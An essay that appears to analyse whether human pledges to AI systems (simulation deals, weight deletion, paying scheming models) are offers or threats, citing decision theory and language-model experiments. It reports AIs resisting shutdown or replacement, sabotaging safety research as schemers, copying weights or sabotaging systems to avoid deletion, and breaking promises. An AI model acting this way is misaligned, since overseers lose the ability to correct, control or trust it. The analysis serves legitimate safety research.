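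The tests disagree only about shutdown. Under the cost condition, a promise to shut down an uncooperative AI is a threat if the humans would rather keep it running, but it can be an ordinary offer if they would rather save the electricity. As in the drowning boy example, the kinder party counts as the extortionist, since simulators who care about AIs would be making a threat while those who feel nothing for them might not be.

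What the humans would be taking away depends on which of the two baselines is used. If nobody had run the simulation, the AI would have had no server to lose. Once the simulation exists, though, shutdown leaves the AI worse off than staying switched on. The test based on a world without threats is also ambiguous. Without the bargain, the humans would not have shut this AI down, but only because they would never have created it. The table counts the pledge as a threat because the test is applied to the harmful act, but the pledge would be an offer if the test compared outcomes.

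By the known-refuser test, shutdown is part of an offer, since humans who expected a refusal would not run the simulation, and the AI would lose its chance of ten planets. This result depends on the size of the reward. If the humans offered the AI only one-tenth of a planet and threatened shutdown if it refused, an AI with *p* at one half would expect to lose more planets than it gained by sparing Earth. It would comply mainly to avoid being shut down, and it would be better off if everyone knew that it would refuse.

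### What the AI wants

So far the AI has valued planets wherever they are. Suppose instead that it cares about its own experiences, and that the universe contains 1,000 planets, all of which the AI has seized in the real world. Elsewhere, humans simulate nine exact copies of it. Each copy knows about the pledge, and the AI and its copies all make the same choice.

| | Nobody runs simulations | Humans run them and the AI spares people | Humans run them and the AI does not |
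|---|---|---|---|
| Real planets held by all copies together | 1,000 | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Average per copy | 1,000 | 108.9 | 100 |

An AI that wants paperclips anywhere cares about the total. The real AI gives up one planet and the nine simulated copies get ten planets each. That leaves 89 more planets to fill with paperclips than there would otherwise have been, so the AI should prefer that humans run the simulations.

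An AI that cares about the average of its own experiences should wish that humans didn't run the simulations. Once the simulations are running, it does slightly better by sparing people, averaging 108.9 planets instead of 100. But it would have had 1,000 if nobody had run them, and the humans run them only because they expect it to give in. Its position is like Bob's after Alice makes her demand, when he does better by paying than by refusing but would have preferred no demand. Adding simulations makes this AI disagree even more with one that cares about the total. With 99 simulations, the total rises to 1,989 planets and the average falls below 20.

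This is why Soares, in the discussion under the essay, calls the pledge a "technical-threat" when humans make it to an AI of the second kind. Humans would have no reason to make the pledge to an AI that was sure to refuse it, and that AI would have been better off if they hadn't made it. He considers the pledge a trade when humans make it to an AI of the first kind, though perhaps one they lack the resources to make.

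Matolcsi replies that he is trying to deal with AIs that want paperclips, not ones that maximise the quality of their experience across copies, and that he never threatens to destroy any paperclips. He thinks that, by most goals an AI might have, it would be good that humans had created simulated versions of it. The reply is sound for AIs with such goals, but it makes the classification depend on a guess about the AI's values. The humans write the pledge before they know what the AI that takes over will want, and the same words could be an offer to one AI and a threat to another.

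They could try to avoid the problem by predicting the AI's choice without running a copy of it. Greenblatt suggests this partly because it would also avoid creating AIs that might suffer. The average of the AI's experiences would then stay at 1,000, or 999 if it spared Earth, so the pledge would no longer be a threat to an AI of this kind. But the AI would also gain nothing by accepting, because no copy would see the ten planets. Matolcsi isn't sure that anyone could accurately predict such a complicated agent without creating something that has experiences.

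Soares later proposed a simpler version. Humans who met an AI that had taken over another planet could introduce themselves and offer it a star in exchange for its surviving makers. Nobody would need to deceive the AI or create copies of it, and the humans would have nothing to switch off. This offer is hard to see as a threat, but the trade works only if the two civilisations are near enough to meet.

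Some AIs would be difficult to reward. Matolcsi imagines one that is miserable because the universe isn't made entirely of paperclips, but doesn't want to shut down because it still hopes to fix that. For such an AI, creating more copies of it is itself a harm, and he thinks it might treat the simulations as a threat however generous their terms. His rule is that humans should create only beings that will eventually be glad to exist, so they would not knowingly simulate this AI. But the AI could then work out that its world must be real and that it had no reward to lose by killing everyone.

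Another AI might want something that humans find abhorrent. If it loved fox-hunting, Matolcsi would offer it 30 planets on which to hunt robot foxes that can't feel anything, instead of ten with real foxes. He has no solution for an AI that would accept no substitute.

### Promises to present-day AIs

People have also begun to work out what they could promise to AIs that exist now or will soon. These promises don't require simulations, and the two sides can talk to each other.

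Redwood Research's essay *Making deals with early schemers* considers schemers that are too weak to take over. Schemers are AIs that hide their aims and act against their developers when they can get away with it, and Redwood studies how to use them safely. In the essay's fictional example, an AI called CoCo-Q sabotages safety research in 2028 and nobody finds out. At the end of the year, the company deploys a more capable successor, which eventually takes over.

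The essay proposes that the company should have paid CoCo-Q to help. The AI might show that it is misaligned, point out security holes, or stop its sabotage. In return, the company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The AI could use the money for any harmless purpose, such as supporting a cause or buying computing time to reflect on its values. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools to check whether the AI had kept its side of the bargain.

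This is clearly an offer when compared with what would happen otherwise. Redwood Research counts an AI as "early" if it has no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. Without a deal, the company will probably replace such an AI with a more capable model, which may have quite different goals, so even a modest payment could leave the early AI better off.

Accepting could still leave the AI worse off. It reveals the AI's misalignment, which gives the company a reason to retrain it, and the AI may remember nothing of the negotiation while the humans keep what they learned. The essay therefore recommends that companies promise compensation for these harms too. Without that promise, the deal might be bad for the AI, but it would not be a threat as long as refusing did not make the AI worse off.

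The company also has to ask whether it is being extorted itself. CoCo-Q sabotages research because it doesn't want humans to discover or change its goals. It would do this even if nobody could pay it to stop, so by the purpose test it isn't extorting the company, just as a noisy neighbour isn't extorting someone who pays them to turn down the music. But if later AIs learned that sabotage leads to a well-paid deal, some might begin sabotaging for the money. Redwood Research suggests paying only AIs that are actually scheming, which would strengthen this incentive.

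Matolcsi's own plan includes a rule to prevent the same problem. If a capable AI in a simulation chooses not to scheme and lets humans train it to share their aims, the humans will save a copy of it from before the training. They will later revive that copy and reward it at least as well as an AI that seized power and then gave it up.

An AI also has to believe what people tell it, and companies routinely test AIs in invented situations. Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI, proposes rules a company could adopt to deal with this in *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*. The company would reserve a pair of markers for statements it guarantees to be true, and would filter those markers out of everything its customers type. It would also promise never to make a model a fake offer of cooperation unless the model understood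 the policy. The draft allows a few exceptions, mainly for testing models that have to withstand any possible input.

Such a policy makes a pledge more believable without making it an offer. A company that really intended to delete a model for refusing to help could say so between the markers without breaking the honesty rule. The policy would still remove one source of error, because the model could trust the company's account of what would follow a refusal.

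The draft comes closer to setting a baseline in its section on compensation. The company would declare that it intends to make up for any harm an AI suffers from helping it, especially if someone had deceived the AI. To work out what it owed, the company would have to compare how the AI fared with how it would have fared without helping. Forethought leaves the details open and describes this part as an intention, not a firm commitment.

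Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has already made an unconditional promise. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models when it retires them and records their preferences, but it has not promised to act on those preferences.

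The promise is partly a safety measure. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement, especially by a model with different values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but it sometimes misbehaved to avoid shutdown when the testers left it no ethical option. Anthropic hopes that models will find retirement less alarming if it can be reversed. The promise doesn't depend on the models' good behaviour, so it belongs in the first row of the table of pledges.

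Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, its current list of models, still included the commitment in early December 2026. By then Claude Opus 4 had been retired for almost six months, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was retired on November 30. Customers can no longer use a retired model, but the company keeps its weights and hopes to make past models available again.

Anthropic has gone further for Claude Opus 3, which retired in January 2026. According to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to the model. In its retirement interview, the model said it would like to continue sharing its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter. The company has not promised to do the same for other models.

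In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, called the original commitments excellent first steps that went beyond anything at other AI companies. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on the welfare of digital minds, also treats the promise as a useful precedent. It is useful partly because later models will know how people treated earlier ones. But the promise may end if Anthropic goes out of business, which gives a model that wants to survive a reason to care whether the company lasts.

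### An AI that its maker could delete

Suppose a company tells one of its models that it will delete the model's weights unless the model helps find security flaws. Whether this is a threat depends on what the model could otherwise expect, and the usual baselines differ more here than in most cases.

If the baseline is what would have happened had the company done nothing, it is a world in which the model doesn't exist. Deletion leaves the model no worse off than that, so the proposal is an offer of continued existence. But this reasoning would let a maker demand almost anything. Parents could tell a child to obey or die and call it an offer, because without them the child would never have been born. Hardly anyone would accept that, which suggests that creating someone doesn't entitle the creator to use non-existence as the baseline for all later dealings with them.

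A moral baseline avoids this conclusion but requires deciding what people owe an AI. Matolcsi thinks they owe even an uncooperative AI a life it is glad to have had. Forethought finds it plausible that makers have some obligation to a model, depending on the nature of its preferences. Someone who regards a model as a tool would say its maker owes it nothing, and so would see no threat.

Under the cost condition, retiring a model differs from deleting it. Keeping a model available to the public is expensive, and Anthropic reports that the total cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. A company that warns a little-used model of its retirement may therefore be describing what it would do anyway. Storing the weights is cheap, and researchers may want to study them later. Deleting them would save the company very little and might lose it something useful, so a plan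 to delete them if the model refuses looks much more like a threat.

Under the known-refuser test, a company has a power over its model that Alice never had over Bob, because it can choose which model to train. If the company knew that a model would refuse any demand backed by deletion, it might drop the demand, and the model would benefit from its policy. Or it might train a different model more willing to help. The refuser would then never have existed in a finished form, so by this test the company would not have been threatening it.

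It isn't even clear who would lose something. Forethought points out that the individual might be the weights, one conversation that runs on them, or a larger system of many such conversations working together. Keeping the weights protects the first. A conversation ends after minutes or hours whether or not the company deletes anything, so an agent that identified with its conversation would already stop in the normal course of events.

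A public promise can partly settle whether a pledge is an offer or a threat. If a company has promised nothing, an offer to store a model's weights in return for help might count as a reward. Once the company has promised to store them regardless, a threat to delete them is a threat to leave the model worse off than it was told to expect. The promise gives both sides a baseline they can look up, which Critch's two civilisations lack.

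It would also complicate Matolcsi's plan for AIs that only want to survive. Suppose such an AI regards storage as a form of survival, and the company that made it has promised to keep its weights. A 25% chance of survival is a gain compared with never having existed but a large loss compared with the promise, so the AI could reasonably call the plan a threat. If its world is a simulation, the humans running it could answer that they never promised anything, since the company was part of the simulation, but the AI would not know it was in a simulation when it had to decide.

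## Whether a refusing AI would ignore, resist or accept a pledge

In an early plan for bargaining with an AI through simulations, Rolf Nelson suggested in 2007 that people could deter a rogue AI by promising to simulate it. If humans later built a friendly superintelligence, it would run copies of the rogue AIs that might have arisen instead, and stop any copy that took over the Earth. A real rogue AI couldn't rule out being one of those copies, so it would have a reason to leave people alone. *Message to Any Future AI*, an essay addressed to such an AI, calls the idea "Rolf Nelson's attack" and uses it to argue that somebody may be testing how the AI treats humans.

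### Refusing to understand

A 2010 comment on LessWrong argued that the AI could avoid such threats by modifying itself, before it first looked at the outside world, so that it would never understand them. Humans who simulated it would see this and realise that they couldn't influence it, so they would have no reason to threaten it. Nelson wanted humans to gain an advantage by moving first, but inside the simulation the AI would move before they could.

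Another reader replied that humans might intend to carry out the threat whether or not the AI had made itself unable to understand threats. An AI that foresaw this might decide to keep understanding them.

The discussion also produced a formula. Suppose the AI wants to finish a long computation. Let *g* be its chance of finishing if it leaves the Earth alone, *h* its chance if it turns the Earth into computer hardware, and *p* the probability that it is in a simulation. A blinded AI always takes the Earth, so it finishes with probability *h* in the real world and never finishes in a simulation. Blinding itself is worthwhile if

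*h*(1 − *p*) > *g*

If taking the Earth raises its chance of finishing from 95% to 99%, it should blind itself only if *p* is below about 4%.

The formula treats *p* as fixed, as a CDT agent would. An LDT agent would also ask whether humans would still simulate an AI if they knew it would blind itself and they couldn't influence it. If they wouldn't, blinding itself makes it almost certain that the AI's world is real, and it can safely take the Earth. If they would, the formula applies.

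An LDT agent doesn't need to blind itself to threats, because it can refuse a threat it understands. Blinding is more useful to an agent that expects to give in. It could also hurt the AI, since an AI that can't follow an argument about simulations will miss generous offers as well as threats. And the AI has to blind itself before it hears of the threat. Today's language models probably never get that chance, because they learn from internet text that includes discussions like this one.

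One reader noticed that the 2010 argument holds only if every AI also ignores threats from everybody, including people it considers irrational, and every simulation of this kind also counts as a threat. The reader asked what definition of a threat the argument was using.

### Two averages

In 2022 Soares explained why he expects threats of this kind to fail. He imagines someone promising to run many copies of the AI in the few worlds where humans survive, and to give a low reward to every copy that betrays them.

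His first answer is that most AIs wouldn't care. An AI that wants paperclips could turn the whole reachable universe into paperclips, for a score of 1. Or it could give humans half and later receive another 1% as a reward, for a score of 0.51. It takes everything. (Matolcsi's plan avoids this objection by asking for one planet instead of half the universe.)

So the other speaker in Soares's dialogue supposes that the AI cares only about its own reward, which runs from 0 to 1. Soares then reasons that if the AI gives in to threats, people will threaten it, and it will end up with many copies whose reward averages 0.5. If it refuses, people will very likely not run the copies, and the one real AI will get a reward of 1, so refusing looks twice as good.

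The figure of 1 depends on what humans do when they meet a refuser. Suppose there is one real AI and the humans can run 99 copies. If they punish a refuser anyway, its average reward is 0.01, far below 0.5. If they would do this with probability *s*, the average reward for refusing is 1 − 0.99*s*, so refusing is better only if *s* is below about one half.

Soares thinks that *s* is low because humans would have to work out whether the AI gives in to threats, see that it definitely doesn't, and then spend resources on punishing it anyway. He argues that nobody can defend the threat by saying that it might work, because the AI will respond only to people who would carry it out knowing that it was useless.

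This is a good objection to people who make a threat and only hope it works, but it is weaker against people who have bound themselves to carry it out, as Alice does when she wires her button to a timer. They could make the threat in the hope that it would work and still be unable to call it off if it didn't. Soares replies that the punishment would then no longer depend on whether the AI gives in, so the AI might as well ignore it. But that is true only if they would punish the AI whatever it did. If they punish only refusers, giving in still raises the AI's average from 0.01 to 0.5.

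He more or less accepts this later. He says an LDT agent might give in to people foolish enough to carry out a useless threat, if nothing else it could ever meet would exploit that. But he expects that impostors would exploit it by making themselves just as foolish. In this example, giving in to humans would leave the AI 0.49 better off. If each impostor left it 0.05 worse off, ten of them would make refusal the better policy.

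The AI might be able to tell the humans from the impostors and give in only to the humans. Soares answers that an AI that clever would manipulate the humans instead. That may well be true, but the threat would then fail because of the manipulation rather than a policy of refusing threats.

| Step in the argument | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| An AI that wants paperclips doesn't mind if its copies get a low reward | Follows from its goals |
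| The AI cares only about its own reward | An assumption made for the sake of argument, which Soares thinks would be hard to bring about |
| Humans wouldn't carry out a threat they knew to be useless | A guess about people |
| Giving in would attract impostors | A guess about the other agents the AI might meet |
| The AI couldn't make an exception for humans | A guess about how well it can read minds |

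Soares calls his view of the other agents a "pretty-strong guess". His argument shows only that refusal is the better policy if that guess is right. It depends on how many agents would disguise themselves, and nobody has data on that.

### Four reactions

An AI that refuses threats could respond to a human pledge in several ways, which require different things of it.

| Reaction | What it requires |
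|---|---|
| Ignore the pledge | A refusal policy, and a test by which the pledge counts as a threat |
| Blind itself to the pledge | The ability to edit itself, and a reason to do so before it learns the details |
| Act against the people who made the pledge | Something to gain from harming or disarming them |
| Accept the pledge as a trade | A use for the reward, and a belief that the humans will pay only if it does its part |

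An AI that ignores a pledge does whatever it would have done if nobody had made one. That isn't necessarily safe for the people who made the pledge, since an AI with a use for the Earth would still take it.

The AI could also ignore the pledge because it is sure its world is real. Soares expects a superintelligence to work this out. The real world contains far more computing power than any simulation inside it, and a convincing explanation of how the AI came to exist. A stock market's reaction to superhuman trades might also be very hard to fake without simulating the people who trade on it. An AI that relied on such evidence would turn down even the most generous offer, so a human couldn't tell from its behaviour alone whether it had a refusal policy.

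The case for active resistance is weak. Soares warns that people who threaten a superintelligence will be squished, but he attributes the danger to the AI's wish for more resources, so it would exist even without a threat. A policy of refusing threats doesn't specify whether to punish the people who make them. Punishment by itself would leave the AI worse off, so if its only aim is to discourage others, its plan to punish is also a threat under the cost condition, and humans with their own refusal policy would ignore it.

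Retaliation can still be worthwhile, as it was for Bob when Alice expected him to press his second button. But the people who would carry out Nelson's threat live in worlds where humans won, and an AI that has seized a different world can't reach them. It could only hurt the people around it and hope that their counterparts in the worlds where humans won had foreseen this and would care.

A company and its model do share a world, so resistance is more plausible in their case. If the company says it will delete the model unless it cooperates, the model has a reason, even under CDT, to prevent the deletion, perhaps by copying its weights or sabotaging the company's systems. An ordinary preference for staying in operation was enough to explain why Claude Opus 4 misbehaved to avoid shutdown in Anthropic's fictional tests. The best evidence of resistance therefore concerns AIs with something to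 lose, whether or not they have a policy about threats.

Accepting a pledge as a trade is the most demanding response, because the AI has to expect the reward to be worth more than what it gives up, after allowing for everyone else who might be simulating it. Soares asks why simulators would reward kindness to humans rather than, say, filling the universe with tiny corkscrews. Humans have some advantage over simulators who want corkscrews, because the AI can read the humans' pledge and knows that people like them exist. But it still has to judge how many of them survive to deliver the reward.

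Greenblatt argues that even if AI takeover is likely, more than one in a thousand civilisations in humanity's position should keep control, and those few could afford to pay for all the others. Soares, however, worries that civilisations that look alike will mostly fail together. He also thinks the survivors would find better uses for the money, such as insuring themselves against rebels at home.

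### Deals that depend on the AI's word

A deal can also fail if the AI accepts it and then breaks it. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, published in 2025 by staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that people shouldn't make deals that depend on a superintelligence keeping its word. MIRI developed much of the theory behind FDT.

In its main example, a laboratory is negotiating with an AI it has built. A reckless competitor is two months away from building a superintelligence that would kill everyone and destroy the laboratory's AI. The laboratory and its AI would both gain if the laboratory let the AI grow into a superintelligence and the AI then used a large part of the universe for human welfare.

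MIRI's staff accept that the AI might be able to make a binding commitment, but they argue that humans couldn't tell it from a lie, or from an honest mistake about what the AI will want when it is smarter. Humans would therefore release an AI that was going to betray them as readily as one that wasn't, and the AI that betrayed them would end up with more. In 2022, Soares imagined someone who looks at an AI's code, thinks it 50% likely to hand over half the universe, and releases it because a quarter of the universe on average seems better than nothing. The AI has no reason to hand over anything, because this person would have released it anyway.

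The essay compares the humans to someone buying a used car for $8,000. A working car is worth $10,000 and a broken one is worth nothing, so buying seems sensible if four out of five dealers are honest. But some dealers are honest only with mechanics, and will bring out a broken car if they can see that the buyer knows nothing about cars.

Sufficiently capable agents could solve the problem by examining each other's minds. In 2014, researchers at MIRI wrote a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program if and only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. They proved that any two FairBots cooperate, even if their code differs. Two superintelligences might do something similar, but humans can't examine an AI and prove what it will do once it becomes much more intelligent.

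Asking for less, such as a single star system, may not help. A star system is about a 10<sup>−24</sup> share of the resources an AI could reach from Earth, so even a tiny chance that the humans had correctly foreseen its choice might seem reason enough for the AI to give one up. But Soares guesses that a superintelligence could look back at how those humans had made their decision and put that chance below 10<sup>−24</sup>, which would take about as much evidence as 80 coin tosses provide.

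These arguments apply to deals in which humans keep their side of the bargain first. In Matolcsi's plan, the AI goes first by sparing people while the humans watch, and the humans hand over the planets afterwards. The humans don't have to prove anything about the AI's mind, though the AI has to trust them. Redwood Research's deals with early schemers are similar, because most of the money stays in escrow until people can check the AI's work.

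*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* accepts that weaker AIs may keep deals, but doubts that an AI's promise would still bind it once it became a superintelligence, just as few adults feel bound by promises they made at age four. The same doubt applies to refusal, since a model that firmly refuses threats today could grow into an AI that gives in to them, or the reverse.

MIRI's staff don't think any of this excuses humans who break their word. In mid-2024, ChatGPT sometimes gave more thorough answers if users promised it $2,000, and some users considered this an ordinary way to write a prompt. The essay objects to making such promises without meaning to pay, even for research. Empty promises also have a practical drawback, because an AI that had learned to expect them from humans would have little reason to accept a real offer.

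### Wording a pledge

Humans who write a pledge can't know what test for threats the AI will apply, so they would be wise to leave out anything that might count as a threat, most obviously penalties. A penalty adds nothing if the AI refuses threats, and if it doesn't refuse them, the humans can often make up for the influence they lose by offering a larger reward.

Treating uncooperative AIs well also reduces the incentive to cooperate, unless the reward for cooperating rises too. Matolcsi's deal offers an AI ten planets for sparing one, so the AI should accept if the probability *p* that it is in a simulation is above 1/11. Suppose the humans also promise *f* planets to an AI that refuses. The AI then gains only 10 − *f* planets by cooperating in a simulation, and should accept if *p* is above 1/(11 − *f*).

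| Planets for an AI that refuses | Extra planets for cooperating | Accept if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1/11 |
| 5 | 5 | 1/6 |
| 9 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0 | Never |

In the last row, the treatment is unconditional, so the incentive disappears. The humans can keep the incentive by guaranteeing something the AI values only a little, such as a server if the AI wants planets, and offering something else as the reward.

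A stricter rule would forbid leaving any simulated AI worse off than if nobody had created it. If an AI cares about the average of its own experiences, leaving out penalties isn't enough to satisfy this rule, because the copies themselves lower that average. The humans could promise never to simulate such an AI, but it could then conclude that its world was real, as Matolcsi's miserable paperclip lover could.

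People will also have to tell AIs some unwelcome things, such as that a company will switch off a model it catches attacking its systems. The company would do this to protect itself, even if no other model ever heard about it. The statement is therefore a warning under the cost condition, and a sensible AI should take it into account whatever its policy on threats. The company could keep the warning separate from any offer and avoid adding any harm beyond what it needs to protect itself.

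Careful wording helps only if it matches what the humans would do. An AI that can predict the humans will judge the pledge by their likely behaviour, so if it expects them to punish AIs that refuse, a pledge that doesn't mention punishment will still look like a threat.

### Would training produce a refusal policy?

So far we have assumed that the AI has a refusal policy. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni doubts that training or competition would clearly favour the decision theories that recommend such a policy. Supporters of these theories often argue that LDT agents will gain more resources than CDT agents and so outcompete them. DiGiovanni replies that a CDT agent can get most of the same benefits by making commitments. Two CDT agents that can read each other's code could even cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma if each runs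 a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

In his view, competition favours agents that others treat well after observing them. This is different from favouring agents that act as they would have wanted to commit to acting, even when committing could never have influenced anyone. An AI shaped this way might refuse a threatener who was watching it but give in to people who had settled on their threat before it existed, which is the situation Nelson's plan would put it in.

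A reader objected that if CDT agents keep modifying themselves to behave like LDT agents, LDT has won in practice. DiGiovanni answered that CDT agents would modify themselves this way only where it affected how others behaved. Elsewhere, following LDT can leave an agent worse off, and competition might select against LDT.

He also cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues on reinforcement learning. Under certain assumptions, agents that learn the value of each action can settle only on a policy that still looks best to them once they expect to follow it. In Newcomb's problem, that policy is to take both boxes.

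*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a 2026 experiment, tested something similar on a language model. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on 32 versions of a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each copy gets 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1.

The researchers sampled 16 answers at a time, scored each by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. Suppose 12 of the 16 cooperate. A cooperator scores 0.47 on average and a defector scores 1.6, so the training favours defection, even though everyone would get 1 point if all 16 cooperated. After 70 steps, the model had learned to defect.

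Training also changed its opinions. It became 3.4 times as likely to say that CDT is the correct decision theory, and it said that cooperating with a twin was irrational in 18 of 20 samples, up from none before training.

The result supports DiGiovanni's doubts, though the researchers had set up the training to produce this effect with few resources. If they had compared whole groups by their combined scores, the training would have favoured cooperation. They think developers are very unlikely to use exactly this kind of training, and they don't know how strong the effect would be in practice. Developers might also reverse the effect by training a model directly on the decision theory they want it to have.

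### What language models say and do

Current models understand these theories well. The usual test is DTBench, which grew out of a dataset that Caspar Oesterheld and others published in 2024. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, DTBench has 407 questions with correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends, and 130 about the model's own attitudes. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the first kind right.

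The 2024 study found that models that were better at decision theory were also more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a forum post from 2026, describes a check in June 2025 in which every model tested took one box. The pattern has held up especially well for Anthropic's models, with a correlation of 0.97 between their scores on the questions with correct answers and their rejection of CDT, compared with 0.55 for OpenAI's models. Nobody has established why, but it could be a by-product of greater ability, or of training on more text from forums where CDT is unpopular.

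When the Kimi researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory was correct, each chose FDT 100 times out of 100. But such answers can depend on the prompt. In another informal test, Fable took both boxes by default, but only one when told to ignore what most philosophers think.

The evidence from games is more mixed. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-off prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Without this information, every model except the old GPT-4o defected almost every time.

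| Model | What happened as the stated similarity rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated most often, 70% of the time, at 80% similarity, then fell back to never cooperating |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defected |
| GPT-4o | Chose unpredictably throughout, and cooperated slightly more at high similarity |

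The models' written reasoning suggests that most of them cooperated out of self-interest, because they took their own choice as a sign of what a similar player would do. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player's choice as independent of its own, as CDT does.

A model that reasons in the first way has part of what it needs to refuse extortion, since it can account for a link between its choice and someone else's prediction of it. But Kundu and colleagues also found that the Gemini and Claude models responded to similarity scores that were random noise. A threatener might persuade such a model that a link exists when it doesn't, or that none exists when one does.

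Willingness to cooperate with a twin or to take one box is also poor evidence that a model would refuse a threat. An EDT agent does both, yet it pays when it receives the termite letter in XOR blackmail. It also pays after receiving the letter in mechanical blackmail, unless it chooses its policy in advance as an updateless agent does. In comments on Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, DTBench's makers explain that EDT and FDT give the same answer to almost all of its questions. Of the 17 attitude questions they list on which Claude Opus 4.7 didn't fully side with EDT, only two distinguish ordinary EDT from the updateless theories. They tentatively plan to add more such questions.

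The surrogate-goal experiment comes closer to testing refusal, because its scenarios contain explicit threats. But Oesterheld and colleagues told the models always to give in to highly effective threats, so the results don't show what the models would have done without that instruction. Some models were reluctant in early trials, which might reflect a refusal policy or only a habit of turning down anything that sounds like a crime. A researcher could tell these apart by varying how accurately the threatener predicts a model and checking whether the model starts giving in when refusal no longer discourages the threat.
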